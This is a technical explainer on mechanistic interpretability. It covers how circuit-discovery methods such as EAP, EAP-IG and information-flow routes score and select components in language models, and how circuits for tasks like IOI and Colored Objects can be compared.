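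faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) ÷ (clean score − corrupted score).

On IOI, the model's average logit difference was 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with a logit difference of 2.29 has a faithfulness of 0.6. The researchers compared circuits built from EAP, EAP-IG and real patching scores.

| Task | What the model has to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
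| IOI | Who receives an object | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6, while patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "She" or "he" after a profession | Patching does better up to 500 edges, but EAP and EAP-IG also pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | A later year to end a span | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP in small circuits |
| Capital–country | The country of a capital | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP |
| Subject–verb agreement | A singular or plural verb | EAP fails until 1,000 edges |
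| Hypernymy | The category of an object | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP about half |

The gap on IOI appeared when the metric was logit difference but not when it was KL divergence. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to an edge the circuit needs, the one from the input to the first MLP block.

EAP-IG scores correlated with real patching scores at above 0.8 on every task, more strongly than EAP scores did. Surprisingly, EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was better mainly among the top 50 edges, which matter most for faithfulness. Three integration steps were enough in the tasks where Hanna and colleagues varied the number, and they chose five to be safe. A simpler method that averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did almost as well, except on subject–verb agreement.

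High overlap with a known circuit is not enough to show that a scoring method works. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the heads in the known IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

*MIB* later compared methods on four models and four kinds of task. It plots faithfulness against the share of edges in the circuit and measures the area between this curve and a perfect score of 1. Lower is better, and random circuits score around 0.7. EAP-IG did best on average. Actually patching each edge scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG also scored 0.02. One possible reason is that the researchers used fewer prompts for patching because it is so slow. Another is that patching tests each edge alone, while evaluating a circuit involves ablating many edges together.

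On IOI in GPT-2, EAP and EAP-IG both scored 0.03, very close to real patching, even though Hanna and colleagues found a large gap between the two methods. The area measure weights every percentage point of edges equally, so differences between circuits with less than 2% of the edges barely affect it. Hanna and colleagues looked mainly at circuits of that size, which are also the ones researchers usually want to interpret.

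### From scores to a circuit

After scoring every edge, the researcher has to decide which ones to include in the circuit. The simplest rule is to keep a fixed share. Li and Subramani, for example, kept between 1% and 30% of components. This gives both tasks circuits of similar size, but if one task relies on only a few components, the rest of its circuit will be borderline ones.

Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, which keeps components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in IOI. Ranking by signed score would leave them out and could produce a circuit that does better than the full model. Two tasks could then appear to share only the components that help both.

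Selecting a fixed share of edges can also include edges that aren't on a complete path from input to output. Hanna and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a greedy search that starts at the logits. At each step, it considers only edges into nodes already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score. Every node then has a route to the output, although some may still have no inputs. The search can add a high-scoring early edge only after it has added the later edges that connect it to the logits.

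After either procedure, they remove nodes without incoming or outgoing edges, and repeat until no such nodes remain. This can shrink a circuit considerably, so two circuits with the same target may differ in size. In subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits with a target of 100 or 200 edges disappeared, and a target of 1,000 left 807 edges with EAP and 916 with EAP-IG.

Another approach is to choose the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness target, which Hanna and colleagues set at 85% for their comparison across tasks. The circuits then explain a similar share of each task's behaviour, but they can differ in size. If one circuit has 100 edges and the other 300, their Jaccard overlap can't exceed one third, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

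Faithfulness targets are also unreliable on individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a prompt on which a circuit of 31 edges missed the model's behaviour by 27% of the gap between clean and corrupted scores. Larger circuits missed it by as much as 80 times the gap. The gap was close to zero on such prompts, so dividing by it turned a small error into a large ratio. Researchers therefore need to set the target on an average over many prompts.

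Averaging edge scores over prompts can hide an edge's effect, because positive and negative effects cancel. An edge that adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half gets an average score of zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes the same problem for scores summed over token positions.

Li and Subramani instead extract a circuit for each prompt and keep the components that appear in at least a certain share of these circuits, usually half. This keeps a few prompts with extreme scores from adding a component to the final circuit. But the result depends on the threshold. When they required a component to appear in every prompt's circuit, the shared components made up only 38.5% of a typical prompt's circuit under EAP-IG.

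*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a competition based on MIB used the variation between prompts differently. The team repeatedly resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign, replaced the greedy search with an optimisation method, and reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores. This combination matched or beat EAP-IG on most tests, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14, where lower is better. A rule that works well for one task can therefore work badly for another, which is a problem when comparing the two.

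### Selecting whole paths or pruning heads first

A list of edges doesn't show which edges carry the same signal. Suppose head A connects to B, and B connects to C, in both tasks. In one task, a signal travels from A through B to C. In the other, B receives one signal from A and sends C a different one that it got from elsewhere. The two tasks share both edges, but only the first task uses the full path from A to C.

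Isolating Path Effects (IPE) selects complete paths from the input to the logits. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, change the signals along one path to remove its effect or replace it with the effect from another prompt. Ordinary path patching often changes a set of paths that share some edges. IPE recovered the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and scored 0.02 on the MIB measure, among the best results. However, Arad and colleagues report that in Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.57 on IOI and 0.54 on multiple-choice questions, not far below random circuits.

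There are far too many paths to test them all. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the strongest paths in time roughly proportional to their number or the size of the problem, but its experiments cover image classifiers and a model of the retina, not language models. The paper also shows an active neuron that has almost no net effect because the paths leading out of it cancel. A method that keeps only the strongest paths can find such a neuron even though a score for the whole neuron would miss it.

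Another way to save time is to remove unpromising heads before patching. *APP* gives each head two scores. One combines the size of the head's weights and activations, and the other uses the difference between its activations on clean and corrupted prompts. The method then runs path patching only on heads that do well on either score. This removes 56% of heads from the search on average and reduces computation by 60% to 93%.

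In the faster method, path patching can't recover a head that the first stage has removed. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, this method found 18 of the 21 heads that full path patching found. In GPT-2 Large, it found only 92 of 193, and its circuit restored 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for full path patching. If the method misses half the heads for one task and few for another, the overlap between the two circuits will partly reflect these omissions.

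### Different scores for the same task

Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models released between 2024 and 2025. They took the top 10% of components for each prompt and kept those that appeared for at least half the prompts. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If a researcher used EAP-IG for one task and RelP for the other, the measured overlap would therefore reflect the difference between the methods more than the difference between the tasks.

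The two methods already disagree in their scores, which had an average rank correlation of 0.36 on the same prompt. EAP-IG also selects more components from early layers. In two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits.

This preference for MLP blocks helps explain the high overlap between tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% contains about 23. Only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks. If two tasks each select 23 of those 26 blocks, they must have at least 20 in common, which gives an overlap of at least 0.77 whatever the tasks are.

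It isn't clear which method is closer to the truth, because Li and Subramani's comparison measures only how much the two agree. Disagreement about borderline components would lower the overlap figure even if both methods found the most important ones.

### New prompts and other circuits

Even when the method is fixed, the circuit depends on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this on IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each sample. Pairs of circuits for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561.

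Some of this variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues computed edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP it was often larger than the mean, so the estimate adds considerable noise.

Their figure probably overstates how unstable a good circuit is, because the resampled circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average. Many circuits were also small, and a few edges can change the overlap of small circuits a lot. For example, two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

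Wu and colleagues show that a better estimate can reduce the variation. EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step equal weight, whereas their method, CEAP, weights it by how much the sender's activation changes during that step. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task in four models. CEAP circuits were often more stable than EAP-IG circuits and otherwise about as stable, with similar faithfulness.

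More prompts will not help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, yet their overlap with the median circuit was as low as 0.086. We would expect this if the model has several sufficient circuits, as in the earlier example of heads whose majority vote determines the output. The result doesn't prove that, because noise could also lower the overlap, and circuits that give the same answers can still differ in confidence.

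*APP* has a similar example from GPT-2 small, where the task is to complete the documentation of a Python function. A circuit found by pruning alone restored 69% of the logit difference, compared with 65% for the path-patching circuit, although it lacked more than a quarter of that circuit's heads. The pruned circuit was slightly larger, so the comparison is not quite even.

Prompt wording matters too, but the evidence is mixed. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of subject–verb agreement templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, higher than for resampling. One difference is that Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over a set of prompts, which can hide differences between templates.

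If wording has a large effect, two tasks may have different circuits only because their prompts have different sentence structures. The tasks may also look similar because a researcher wrote both sets of prompts from the same template.

### What to hold fixed across two tasks

Both tasks need the same scoring method, number of integration steps and type of ablation, and the same metric where possible. Hanna and colleagues used the logit difference for IOI and a difference in probabilities for greater-than, because greater-than has many correct answers. KL divergence works for both tasks, although Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have produced a faithful hypernymy circuit that lacks some of the heads that work against the right answer.

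The two tasks should have the same number of prompts and equally varied templates. Resampling the prompts for each task shows how much its circuit varies between samples. If circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.56, an overlap of 0.50 between two tasks is weak evidence that their circuits differ. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 samples.

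Two tasks' circuits usually can't be matched on both size and faithfulness, so a researcher can compare them once at equal size, counted after pruning, and once at equal faithfulness. If the tasks look similar only at equal size, the similarity may come from borderline components.

Using one method throughout still leaves its bias in the comparison. In Gemma 2, for example, EAP-IG would fill both circuits with MLP blocks. Repeating the whole comparison with RelP tests whether the overlap depends on that bias.

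## How information-flow routes are extracted and compared

Information-flow routes can be extracted from one ordinary run of the model, without the corrupted prompt that path patching and its gradient estimates need. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) measure how much each vector contributes to the sum wherever the model adds vectors together, then follow the large contributions back from the prediction to the input. This works for any prediction, including those for which a corrupted prompt would be hard to write.

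### A graph of token representations

Here the nodes are states of the residual stream and the components are edges between them, whereas in the graphs described so far the components are the nodes. Each token position has two nodes per layer, one after the attention heads add their outputs and one after the MLP block adds its own. An attention head connects a node at one position to a node at the same or a later position. The MLP block and the residual connection, which carries the stream forward unchanged, each connect the two nodes at a single position.

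A head usually attends to several positions, so Ferrando and Voita split its output by source token. If a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.7 and "John" a weight of 0.3, its output is 0.7 times a vector computed from "Mary" plus 0.3 times a vector computed from "John". In general, the contribution of head h from position j to position i is

αʰᵢⱼ · fʰ(xⱼ)

Here α is the attention weight, and fʰ normalises the stream at position j and multiplies it by the head's value and output matrices. The method treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants for the prompt, so the head's output is a sum with one term for each source token.

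On a 15-token prompt, the last position in GPT-2 small receives 181 vectors in each attention layer. Each of the 12 heads contributes one vector from each of the 15 source positions, and the residual connection contributes one more.

### How much a vector contributes to a sum

If y is the sum and z one of the vectors in it, then

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) ÷ (total proximity of all the vectors in the sum)

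The L1 length ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of y's coordinates. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that the proximity is roughly how much shorter the sum would be without z. For example, if a node receives the vectors (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1), their sum is (4, 1), which has an L1 length of 5.

| Vector | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
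|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1/3 |
| (0, −1) | 6 | 5 − 6 = −1, set to 0 | 0 |

The third vector reduces the second coordinate from 2 to 1, but it gets no credit because it opposes the sum. For the same reason, the method could miss a head that suppresses a wrong answer.

Large vectors that cancel each other can also get an importance of 0. If the vectors are (9, 0), (−6, 0) and (1, 0), their sum is (4, 0). The first two are at distances of 5 and 10 from the sum, both greater than the sum's length of 4, so they get an importance of 0 and the smallest vector gets 1.

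The result also depends on how finely one divides the model. If a single component had produced both (3, 1) and (0, −1), its output would be (3, 0), with an importance of 3/5 instead of 2/3. Ferrando and Voita note that MLP blocks generally have higher importance than attention heads. They expect this because the method splits the attention layer into many pieces but treats the MLP block as one piece.

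### Tracing back from the prediction

The search for the route has three steps:

1. Start at the top of the residual stream, at the position where the model makes its prediction.
2. Compute the importance of every edge into the current node, and keep those above a threshold τ.
3. Move to the nodes at the other end of those edges, and repeat until the search reaches the input.

Ferrando and Voita used a τ of 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Llama 2. With 181 vectors in the sum, the average importance is about 0.0055, so a τ of 0.03 keeps only contributions more than five times the average. An MLP block's contribution is compared only with that of the residual connection, so it passes the threshold much more easily. We may therefore learn little about two tasks from finding that both have routes through most of the MLP blocks. Ferrando and Voita suggest that one could set separate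 thresholds for heads and MLP blocks, but they didn't test this.

A fixed τ can also distort comparisons between short and long prompts, because a head that attends to more tokens may split its output into smaller pieces.

The threshold τ applies to each edge separately. At τ = 0.03, an edge with an importance of 0.05 stays in the route even if the node it leads to has an importance of only 0.05 one step later, for a product of 0.25%. But 25 contributions of 0.02 each would all be dropped, although together they make up half the sum.

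The search also starts from the whole final representation, which determines the logits of every token in the vocabulary. So in IOI, a head that promotes "Mary" and "John" equally can be in the route even though it doesn't affect the logit difference.

Ferrando and Voita extracted the routes for 50 IOI prompts in 5 seconds. They compare this with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC, which patches edges one by one. The method does not have this roughly hundredfold speed advantage over gradient methods such as EAP, which are also fast.

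### Comparing the routes of two tasks

Each route describes a single prediction, so comparing tasks requires combining routes across prompts. Ferrando and Voita count a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its contributions is in the route. A head's activation frequency for a task is the share of the task's prompts on which the head is active.

Subtracting one task's frequencies from the other's shows which heads differ. For example, a head that is active on 95% of the prompts for one task and 93% for the other looks generic, while one at 80% and 20% looks specific to the first task. The frequencies don't measure how much a head contributes. At a τ of 0.03, a head with an importance of 0.031 on every prompt has the same frequency as one with an importance of 0.3.

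The other approach needs no threshold. For each prediction, Ferrando and Voita add up each head's importance over all source tokens and list the totals alongside each MLP block's importance. For Llama 2-7B this gives a vector of 1,056 numbers, one for each of the 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks. Predictions that use the model in similar ways should have similar vectors. However, the vectors omit source positions, so two tasks can have the same vector even if their heads read from different tokens.

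### Results on IOI and greater-than

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, but also included several heads that were active on nearly every prompt and are not in the known circuit. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the frequencies for prompts with three different names, these generic heads disappeared. They found similar routes in OPT-125m, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads.

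The previous-token heads were important for both kinds of prompt, so Ferrando and Voita conclude that they are not specific to IOI. Yet these heads are part of the circuit found by path patching. Both results can be right because a previous-token head performs the same operation on almost any text, so its frequency hardly changes, but its output depends on the names in the prompt. Replacing that output with one from a prompt with other names disrupts the heads that use it. Subtracting frequencies measures whether a head is more active in one task, so it can miss a head that is equally active in both but carries different information.

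The greater-than task shows the same thing. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the original study of this task, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used corrupted prompts whose first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that all the heads important for the normal prompts were also important for the 01 prompts, so subtraction did not identify any of them as specific to the task. When the year ended in 00 instead, the known greater-than heads became less important, and subtraction showed a difference. Their explanation is that a year ending in 01 still requires a comparison, because 00 would be a wrong answer, whereas any number fits after 00.

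### Is patching fragile?

Ferrando and Voita conclude from the greater-than result that patching is fragile because its results depend on which contrast a person chooses. The choice does matter, as the induction heads in IOI showed.

This experiment compared information-flow routes only with each other. It shows that the difference between two sets of routes depends on the contrast, which is a problem for the route method whenever it is used to isolate a task. It doesn't show that patching with 01 gives a wrong answer. For example, a head that carries the starting year to the end of the sentence is just as active after 1701 as after 1732, but it carries 01 in one case and 32 in the other. Patching its activation from the 01 prompt into the 1732 prompt could make the model predict an end year such as 1715, which would correctly reveal the head.

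A patching experiment tests why the model gives one answer rather than another, so changing the alternative answer changes what the experiment measures. *MIB* gives the example of an IOI prompt in which a random name replaces one of the original names. The task is then to prefer the indirect object to a random name, which differs from simply producing the indirect object.

Routes have an advantage when no suitable contrast exists, or when the researcher wants to see the components needed for both prompts. For the Merkel and Biden prompts, a route could include the component that establishes that the answer is a country, but it would also include many generic ones.

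Ferrando and Voita also argue that self-repair doesn't affect routes, because extracting a route doesn't remove anything from the model. This is true of the name mover heads in indirect object identification (IOI), which get credit for what they write even though backup heads could replace them. But the route doesn't show that the name movers are replaceable, and it can leave out the backup heads because they are dormant.

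### Contributions and causes

*MIB* classifies the method as non-causal. Importance measures how much each term contributes to a sum. It doesn't measure how removing a term would change the model's output, because later components might ignore the missing vector, depend on it heavily or compensate for it.

The largest gap is that a route shows what a head moved but not why the head attended there, because the method holds the attention weights constant. The S-inhibition heads in IOI act through the name movers' queries. They can still appear in a route because they write to the residual stream at the last position, but their importance depends on how much of that stream they account for. The threshold could therefore remove a small vector that redirects a later head's attention and keep a larger one that has no effect on the answer.

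Two tasks can therefore have the same route for different reasons. Suppose a head copies a name to the end of the sentence in both tasks. In one task it attends to that name because another name was repeated, and in the other because the question asked for the first person mentioned. The head moves the same value and has the same edge in the route in both tasks. Path patching into the head's query would distinguish the two cases.

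*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent method for scoring input tokens, accounts for how attention weights are computed, which information-flow routes leave out. It masks some of the prompt, runs the model on the masked and original prompts, and divides the change in the response's log-probability among the masked tokens. Suppose that restoring the tokens raises an attention weight from 0.2 to 0.8 and the attended value from 1 to 3. The output rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. DeltaTrace assigns 1.0 of this to the value (its change of 2 times the average weight of 0.5) and 1.2 to the attention weight (its change of 0.6 times the average value of 2). It then traces the 1.2 back through the query and key. An information-flow route would attribute the whole output of 2.4 to the attended token.

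DeltaTrace can also assign negative scores, so tokens that oppose the response no longer get a zero. However, it requires a second run on a masked prompt, so its results again depend on a contrast between two prompts.

### Kinds of text in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita also studied Llama 2-7B on ordinary text, where there is no obvious corrupted prompt. They computed importance vectors for the tokens in 1,000 sentences from web pages and projected them onto a plane. Function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, clustered by part of speech. Content words mostly fell into one large cluster, although verbs were somewhat separate from nouns. The vectors depended more on the current token than on the next one, and they differed clearly between the first piece of a word and later pieces.

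One isolated cluster consisted almost entirely of the first full stop in a text. In most layers, the heads and MLP blocks added almost nothing at that position. Later tokens attended to it the same way they attended to the marker that opens the text, even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation such as "St."

These patterns can distort comparisons between tasks. If the answer follows a preposition in one task and a digit in another, the tasks' importance vectors may differ because of the last token in the prompt, even if the model computes the answer in the same way. A comparison should therefore match the final tokens of the prompts where possible.

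Some heads in the same model specialised by domain. Ferrando and Voita averaged each component's importance separately over web text, computer code, sums and text in four languages. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text, and different heads stood out for addition, code and non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, though several were active for only one of the two. Ferrando and Voita found heads for non-English text in general but none for a particular language, which they suggest is because the training data contained too little text in each.

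They checked some of these heads by examining their weights, which show the words a head tends to promote whatever the prompt. One head important for code promoted "Java", "Xcode" and "Android", and one important for non-English text promoted words and characters from several other languages. This supports the claim that the heads are specialised, and it doesn't rely on the importance formula. But they did not remove the heads to see whether the model's code or translations got worse.

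### Benchmark scores

*MIB* tested whether routes make faithful circuits by applying the importance formula to the usual graph, in which components are nodes. The importances of the edges into each node add up to 1, so they do not show which nodes matter, and ranking all the edges together would not work. *MIB* therefore built the circuits with a greedy search from the logits.

The scores below are for Llama-3.1 8B and use the same area measure as before, so lower is better. Since the benchmark tests circuits with up to half the edges and then the full model, circuits that recovered none of the behaviour would score about 0.75.

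| Task | Random circuits | Information-flow routes | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Science questions (easy) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Science questions (hard) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Routes beat random circuits in 8 of 11 cases across all models and tasks, sometimes narrowly, and never came close to EAP-IG. On IOI in GPT-2 small they scored 0.42, against 0.03 for EAP-IG (lower is better). The routes in that model contain most of the known IOI heads, but a circuit also needs the right edges, and generic edges make up much of the limited number it can include.

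The benchmark favours methods that use a contrast, because it ablates edges by replacing activations with those from corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 small, EAP's score on IOI worsened from 0.03 to 0.29 when it used average activations instead of corrupted ones. The lack of a contrast could therefore explain much of the routes' poor result in this model, but it can't explain their result in Llama-3.1, where EAP with average activations still scored 0.04.

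In another test, the researchers trained a small transformer to solve IOI with a circuit they had specified, and measured how often each method ranked a real edge above an irrelevant one. Routes and EAP-IG both scored 0.71, compared with 0.44 for random scores. But patching each edge scored only 0.28, which suggests this test may be a poor guide to how methods perform on ordinary models.

Routes describe some tasks better than others, which is a particular problem for measuring shared computation. In Llama-3.1, routes describe arithmetic fairly well but describe IOI worse than random circuits do. The two tasks' routes could therefore have low overlap because the IOI route is wrong, even if the tasks share much of their computation.

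### Following a model through training

The method takes little compute, so it is practical to compare many versions of a model. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) extracted routes from OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 40 points during training and again at the end. Their prompts covered 160 facts in ten relations, such as countries and their capitals or books and their authors.

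The heads were sorted by how widely the model used them. A head was general if it was in the routes for more than 10% of all token positions on average. A relation-answer head passed the same threshold on the answers for one relation, but was neither general nor active on names and answers across the whole dataset. An answer-specific head passed it only for a single fact. The classification is useful for comparing tasks because the general heads can be removed first, so that heads used in nearly every prompt don't count as evidence that two relations are alike.

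Between the first snapshot and the final model, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. The general heads stayed fairly consistent with those in the final model. The answer-specific heads changed far more, and even those in the last snapshot before the final model had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.2 with the final set.

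Hakimi and colleagues interpret this as heads changing roles. However, more than two thirds of the training took place between that last snapshot, at 200,000 steps, and the final model, at about 650,000. Some of the turnover may also be noise, because an answer has only a few tokens and a single contribution that crosses τ can change whether a head counts as answer-specific.

All 32 MLP blocks were active throughout, and most counted as general even with a threshold of 90%. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may be because each block combines many neurons. They did not check the routes against patching, which would have taken too much computation for so many snapshots. They also could not extend the study to the Pythia models, whose attention heads and MLP blocks run in parallel.

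### Long reasoning outputs

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a route traced from the answer may lead mainly to that reasoning. Pan and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B with a different attribution method, on questions that required finding several facts in a long text. When the model wrote out its reasoning, over 90% of the attribution went to the reasoning tokens, and the share of relevant input tokens ranked in the top 10% by attribution fell from 26% to under 10%.

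If a model ends two tasks by copying a result from its reasoning, the routes traced back from the final answers may look alike even if the model found those results in very different ways.

Their method, FlashTrace, extends the proximity formula to a whole span of text. It sums the representations of all the answer tokens, and sums each source token's contributions to them. The vector that a head computes from a source token is the same wherever the head sends it, so FlashTrace computes it once and multiplies it by the total attention weight. It then traces back from the reasoning tokens, weighted by their importance in the first pass. Pan and colleagues report that this is more than 130 times faster than existing methods. However, contributions to different answer tokens can cancel when added together.

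Liang and colleagues tested these methods by masking the highest-ranked input tokens step by step and measuring how fast the response's log-probability fell. On all 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B, the original information-flow routes outperformed four other methods, including one that measures the effect of tokens by masking them. FlashTrace outperformed the original routes on 12 tasks, and DeltaTrace on 11.

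Routes can therefore identify input tokens that the response depends on, despite their poor results on circuits in *MIB*. Both findings can hold because a method can give a token the right total importance while tracing its influence through the wrong components.

Other recent methods also trace influence between tokens. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) follows attention weights from the answer back through the reasoning, though it does not claim that attention fully explains how a model reasons. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up contributions over all direct and indirect paths between two tokens in models that take both images and text. Like FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, these methods produce scores for tokens. To tell whether two reasoning tasks share components, a researcher would have to keep the scores of the individual heads and MLP blocks at each step.

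## A full comparison of two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to compare indirect object identification (IOI) with a seemingly unrelated task, naming the colour of an object. They released the study in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They wanted to know whether explaining how a model does one task helps to explain how it does others. If a model used a separate circuit for every task, the full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

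### The two tasks

A prompt in the Colored Objects task lists three objects on a table, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and then asks "What color is the pencil?" Merullo and colleagues adapted the task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They chose from 17 objects and eight colours, and did not repeat an object or colour within a list. Each prompt begins with a solved example about other objects, which shows the model that the answer should be a colour.

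In both IOI and Colored Objects, the model has to choose one of several candidate words from earlier in the prompt and copy it. The researchers picked Colored Objects because they had noticed this similarity, so we can't infer from their result how much computation two arbitrary tasks share.

The comparison used 1,000 prompts for each task. It was run on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads (384 in total), because GPT-2 Small did poorly on Colored Objects. GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name above the other one on every IOI prompt. On Colored Objects it always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

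The corrupted prompts for the colour task ask about a different object. In the IOI pair that Merullo and colleagues use to explain their method, the corrupted prompt makes the other person the giver. Each change alters only which word occurs twice, so the two searches are comparable.

### Three rounds of patching

The researchers followed the backward search of Wang and colleagues:

1. They patched each head's path to the logits. In both tasks this revealed mover heads, a more general name for the name movers of IOI.
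2. They patched paths to the mover heads' queries. The two tasks gave different heads here.
3. They patched paths to the values of the heads from the previous round. In both tasks this led to duplicate-token and induction heads.

| Role | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Largely the same heads, such as 6.4 and 9.3 |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | Content-gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 |
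| Copy the answer | Mover heads, such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5 | Largely the same heads |
| Suppress a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | No head with a large effect |

The two circuits use the repetition in opposite ways. In IOI, the repeated name is the wrong answer, and the inhibition heads direct the mover heads' attention away from it. In Colored Objects, the repeated word names the object the question is about, and the content-gatherer heads use it to direct the mover heads' attention towards that object's colour.

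The evidence for the content gatherers' role comes from a separate experiment. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend mainly to the object in the question and to the word "color". When Merullo and colleagues blocked the heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, roughly chance. It was 49.9% when they did the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Blocking only the attention to the object also lowered accuracy to roughly chance, but blocking only the attention to "color" did not lower it. This doesn't show that the heads ignore the word, because the rest of the prompt already makes it clear that the answer is a colour.

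The mover heads differ in importance between the tasks. Head 15.14 accounts for 28% of the logit difference in Colored Objects and 16.15 for another 13%, whereas 18.5 matters much more in IOI. The negative mover head 19.1 has the largest direct effect of any head in IOI but contributes only about 1% in Colored Objects. Negative mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, whereas 19.1 attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict the correct name.

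### Counting the shared heads

To compare the circuits, Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads from each round of patching, the smallest share that included the heads they considered part of either circuit. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The other seven were the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head in IOI, and the three content gatherers in Colored Objects.

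They caution that they have no exact way to quantify overlap, partly because researchers lack a clear criterion for when a component belongs to a circuit. They chose the 2% cutoff after seeing which heads mattered, and a different cutoff could change the overlap figure. Head 18.5 also counts as fully shared, even though it matters much more in one task than in the other. Li and Subramani object that a count alone cannot show whether the tasks share an algorithm or just use heads that every task needs.

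A head that is missing from a circuit may still be active. In Colored Objects, the inhibition heads attended to the three listed colours and to the answer in the solved example. But they didn't favour the wrong colours over the right one, so their signal did not help the mover heads choose. Patching them improved the logit difference by about 1% to 3%, so they were slightly harmful. Head 19.1 mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing little. It typically gave less than 5% of its attention to the listed colours and the earlier answer.

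### Two control tasks

A figure of 78% means little if any two tasks in GPT-2 Medium would give a similar one. Merullo and colleagues therefore traced circuits for two more tasks, using a smaller set of 200 examples for each.

In the greater-than task, the model completes a span of years with a later year. Of the 18 components in its circuit, four (22%) are also in the Colored Objects circuit and three (17%) are also in the IOI circuit. Three of the shared components are induction heads, which match the repeated start of the year. The fourth, head 14.14, attends to the last two digits of the starting year and works as a mover head in Colored Objects. The model compares the numbers mostly in its MLP blocks.

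The other control, World Capitals, uses prompts such as "The capital of France is", which do not contain the answer. Early MLP blocks add information about the country at the position of "France", and later heads carry the capital to the end of the prompt. Earlier research on factual recall had described this process, so the researchers expected the last step to use mover heads. Four of the circuit's 16 components (25%) are also in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and all four are mover heads.

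World Capitals also shows how broad a mover head's role can be. In IOI, a mover head attends to "Mary" and promotes "Mary". In World Capitals, the same kind of head attends to "France" and promotes "Paris", because the MLP blocks have changed the information stored at that position. These count as the same function if we describe the head as moving information, but not if we describe it as copying a word.

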